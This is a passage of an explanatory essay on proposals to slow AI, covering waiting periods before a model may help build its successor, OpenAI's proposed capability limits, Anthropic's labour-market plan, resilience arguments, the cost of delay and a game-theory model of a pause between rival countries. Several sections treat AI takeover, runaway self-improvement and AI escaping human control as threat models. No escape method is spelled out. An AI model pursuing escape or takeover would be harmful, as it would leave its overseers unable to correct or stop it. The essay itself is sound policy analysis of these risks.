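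Thierer and Thielman see a contradiction between the bill and Sanders's earlier proposals to fund public programmes from AI companies' profits, since slower development would leave less profit to share. The lost revenue would be a real cost, but a government can pursue both policies without contradiction, just as it can tax cigarettes while trying to reduce smoking.

### Speed limits and waiting periods

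Amodei opposes a halt but wants to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. At present, a company can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

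Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that no security incident caused the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

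Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As scientists did during the recombinant DNA moratorium, Anthropic used the time to take precautions against dangers that people had already identified.

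Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is absurdly short. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, the waiting periods add only:

6 × 14 = 84 days

They would add 360 to 540 days, at 60 to 90 days each. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon with no idea where the edge is. He argues that the driver has to stop, not just slow down.

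The comparison works well when the driver doesn't know where the edge is but does know that there is a canyon and that driving into it would be fatal. On a flat plain, fog would justify slowing down but not stopping for good. Most of AI's economic and psychological effects look damaging but survivable, so Häggström's argument for stopping depends on his fear of losing control of AI.

A 14-day wait has some use. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks it would prevent a runaway loop in which each model starts improving the next before anyone has reviewed it. But it is too short to reveal social effects. In the Oxford trial, people's enthusiasm for a warm chatbot faded over four weeks. Anthropic's waiting period also restricts its researchers' use of a model, not the public's. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limits could also apply to deployment, which would make them better suited to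 these effects.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as people gained confidence in safety methods and as human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal would require safeguards before each step up.

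Their reason is close to the argument from unpredictability. Even if an AI were perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". But they identify a specific harm, loss of control, and they are concerned that people can't understand the system, rather than its effects on society. The limits would also be hard to define. AI can already outperform experts at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy, so regulators would have to decide which abilities count.

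### Slowing the rollout instead

In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan aimed much more directly at economic effects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that nobody can confidently forecast how, or how fast, AI will reduce the demand for workers, and recommends preparing for three levels of disruption:

- At about 5 percent unemployment, the government would pay for training, top up the wages of people forced into worse-paid jobs and reward firms for keeping their staff.
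- At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and support the hardest-hit sectors.
- At unprecedented levels, it might need a basic income or a public share in AI companies' profits.

At the middle level, Anthropic says that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, policymakers will need to consider the pace of its rollout, and might, for example, pay firms to replace workers gradually. This is one of the few current proposals to treat slower *use* as a remedy. Unpredictability is the reason to prepare, but the government would slow the rollout only after a specific harm had begun to appear.

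Unemployment may be a poor signal for this purpose, because AI might first make it harder for young people to find work. Anthropic recommends also watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income. In late 2026 unemployment was still below the lowest level in the plan.

The table compares the proposals:

| Proposal | What it would limit | Main danger | Role of unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
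| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Loss of safety and control | The ban stays until scientists agree that it is safe |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs and related research | AI takeover | Justifies very low limits |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Development of advanced AI | Superintelligence | None evident |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using new models to build better ones | Runaway self-improvement | Gives people time to study each model |
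| OpenAI's limits | How far AI surpasses people | Loss of control | People may not understand the system |
| Anthropic's economic plan | Speed at which firms replace workers | Mass unemployment | Reason to prepare for several outcomes |

None of them calls for restraint purely because AI's effects are unknown. Unpredictability mostly affects how strict the limits are, how long they last or how much people should prepare.

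Staged release, like the limited tests that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, could do more about unforeseen effects. A company might release a new companion chatbot to some adults first and to teenagers only later. Staged release works only if someone has the power to stop the next stage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the economic plan, Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. But he would restrict this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse, so a government could not use it against a chatbot that made people lonelier.

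There is a reasonable motive for barring regulators from blocking products over unforeseen effects. Every product might have some, so officials could use that power to block whatever they disliked. A safer alternative would let a regulator delay the next stage of a release if the previous stage had produced measured evidence of harm. Nobody would need to predict the harm, but officials would have to show that it had happened.

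### The case for resilience

Some critics of precaution think people should worry less about preventing unknown harms and more about being able to recover from them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with them after they appear.

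Anticipation works well when people know which dangers are likely and what to do about them. Otherwise it wastes resources. Suppose a society can imagine 100 disasters, one of which will happen, and can afford to guard against ten. If it has no idea which one is coming, it has only a 10 percent chance of guarding against the right one. The same money spent on hospitals, emergency savings and skilled repair crews would help people cope with whichever disaster happened.

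Wildavsky also thought people become safer by taking small risks and learning from the results. Jogging slightly raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. A rule against anything that might cause a heart attack would forbid jogging and leave people less healthy.

Thierer applied similar reasoning to digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that companies should generally be free to try new things and that governments should deal with problems as they develop. He warned that people would never get the best outcomes if policy always guarded against the worst case.

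Narayanan and Kapoor defend resilience on slightly different grounds. They argue that people disagree too deeply about AI's future to settle on the odds of different outcomes, so governments should prefer measures that help across many possible futures, such as stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers, systems for reporting incidents, and research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers. They argue that this would make society more fragile, because millions of people would depend on the same few models and one flaw could affect them all.

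Resilience is a suitable response to many of AI's possible economic effects. Unemployment insurance helps a laid-off translator whether she lost her job because of AI, a trade war or a recession. Psychological effects are harder to address, because people can't insure their friendships. But people who still have clubs, relatives and affordable therapists can turn to them for support if a chatbot proves disappointing or a company withdraws it.

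The main objection is that resilience works only if people can recover. No society can recover from human extinction, and treatment in adulthood can't fully undo the effects of a lonely childhood. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, agree that humanity could probably survive everything on their list except AI takeover, and Wildavsky's critics would have to concede that most of AI's social effects are survivable too.

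Resilience also takes time to build. Suppose a country can retrain 1 percent of its workers each year. If AI displaces 5 percent of them over ten years, retraining easily keeps up. If AI displaces the same 5 percent over two years, 3 percent of workers will still be waiting for retraining at the end. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. Slower deployment therefore makes resilience more effective, and governments can pursue both.

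### What a delay would cost

Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he is well aware that delay can also do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone in the same position today might die because of a delay in AI research. Around 62 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a six-month delay would lead to about 310,000 more deaths.

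Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880. People then could not have worked out how electricity would change cities, factories and family life by studying it for a few years. They would have learned very little and lost years of electric light, and later of refrigeration and X-rays.

This objection is strong against a long pause in which nobody uses the technology, but weaker against a gradual rollout. Electricity spread over decades, and people worked out how to prevent fires and electrocutions along the way. The AI scenarios that worry people most, however, would unfold over a few years.

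In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and he supposes that a superintelligence could end ageing and most disease. If the average person could then expect to live another 1,400 years instead of 40, going ahead would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below:

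1 − (40 ÷ 1,400) ≈ 97 percent

This compares going ahead immediately with never going ahead, but a short delay is a very different choice. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, so a one-year delay would deny that share the chance of a much longer life. On the same figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In many of Bostrom's models, the best course is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

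His calculation considers only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations will accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The figure of 1,400 years is also a very bold forecast. Someone who believes that AI's effects are unpredictable has little reason to trust it, though they should be equally wary of assuming that the cures would never come.

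The harm done by a delay also depends on what is delayed. A worldwide halt to training might hold up thousands of cancer drugs, while postponing a companion app for teenagers would hold up none. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial uses of AI and would hurt financial markets. People worried about particular social effects can usually avoid most of these harms by restricting only the products that cause those effects.

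### Competition between countries

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would let a rival win. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Shortly after the October 2025 statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

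Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to ask whether two selfish countries might prefer to pause. In their model, each country either races or pauses. Racing improves a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. Pausing is slower but carries no risk. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale.

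Suppose that the countries are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. With little uncertainty about the race, a country that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Racing is then worth:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

This is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. A mutual pause is therefore stable if both countries think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The table shows what happens when the model's measure of uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2:

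| | Less uncertainty | More uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing against a country that pauses | 82% | 68% |
| Both countries race if *C* is below | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Both pause, whatever the other does, if *C* is above | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each country will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because cutting corners then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

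Roussel and colleagues describe this measure as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Their formula doesn't quite represent that, because one of the two countries always wins. The measure behaves more like luck, because a higher value makes the result depend less on who is ahead or who cuts corners. A model in which both might fail could give different numbers.

The result also does not show that unpredictability alone justifies a pause. In the model, the only drawback of racing is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues identify the key variable as how much harm losing control would cause. They admit that countries' present beliefs leave limited room for a pause, but think that room is growing as experts, governments and the public become more worried.

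Competition between countries makes it harder to protect wages from AI than to protect friendships. If Chinese teenagers become attached to AI companions, American teenagers don't benefit from doing the same. A country can therefore regulate children's chatbots without waiting for others, as Australia did with social media, and still get most of the benefit. Slowing the use of AI at work would be much harder to do alone, because the country's firms compete with foreign ones that may be using AI to cut costs.

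### Who would control the pace

Any limit on AI gives someone the power to enforce it. The draft treaty would require governments to track chips around the world and inspect data centres, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could create openings for authoritarian rule. Thierer and Thielman call the Sanders-Casar bill an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech. An unrestrained race may also concentrate power, by leaving a few companies in charge of systems that everyone depends on. Smaller measures carry less of this danger, because an agency that can enforce a 60-day wait has far less power than one that can prohibit a field of research.

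Companies could limit themselves instead, but outsiders doubt that they would do so for long. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that each of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf is particularly sceptical of Amodei's plan to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers around them may also apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

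Calls for a pause meet a similar suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an international means of slowing or pausing AI so that society could catch up. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post from that month, calls this convenient for a company whose revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

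Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against that, because six weeks is a long time in a race where Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends for everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry towards better safety practices also leads it towards superintelligence.

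Amodei asks for a law that binds every company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Liability is useful for unforeseen effects because a court can judge a harm after it happens, even if nobody listed it beforehand. It works poorly for harms that no single company caused, such as a general decline in friendship.

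Americans seem to favour slower AI development. AP-NORC polling published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In an earlier Future of Life Institute poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for restraint, so its wording deserves some caution, but its result is consistent with AP-NORC's.

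Neither finding explains why people want to slow down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may fear losing their job, distrust the companies or feel unable to keep up. In a democracy, voters can ask for a change to come more gradually without proving that it will hurt them. But agreeing that AI is moving too fast doesn't require people to give anything up, and they might answer differently if a pollster asked how long they would wait for a new cancer treatment in exchange for slower development.
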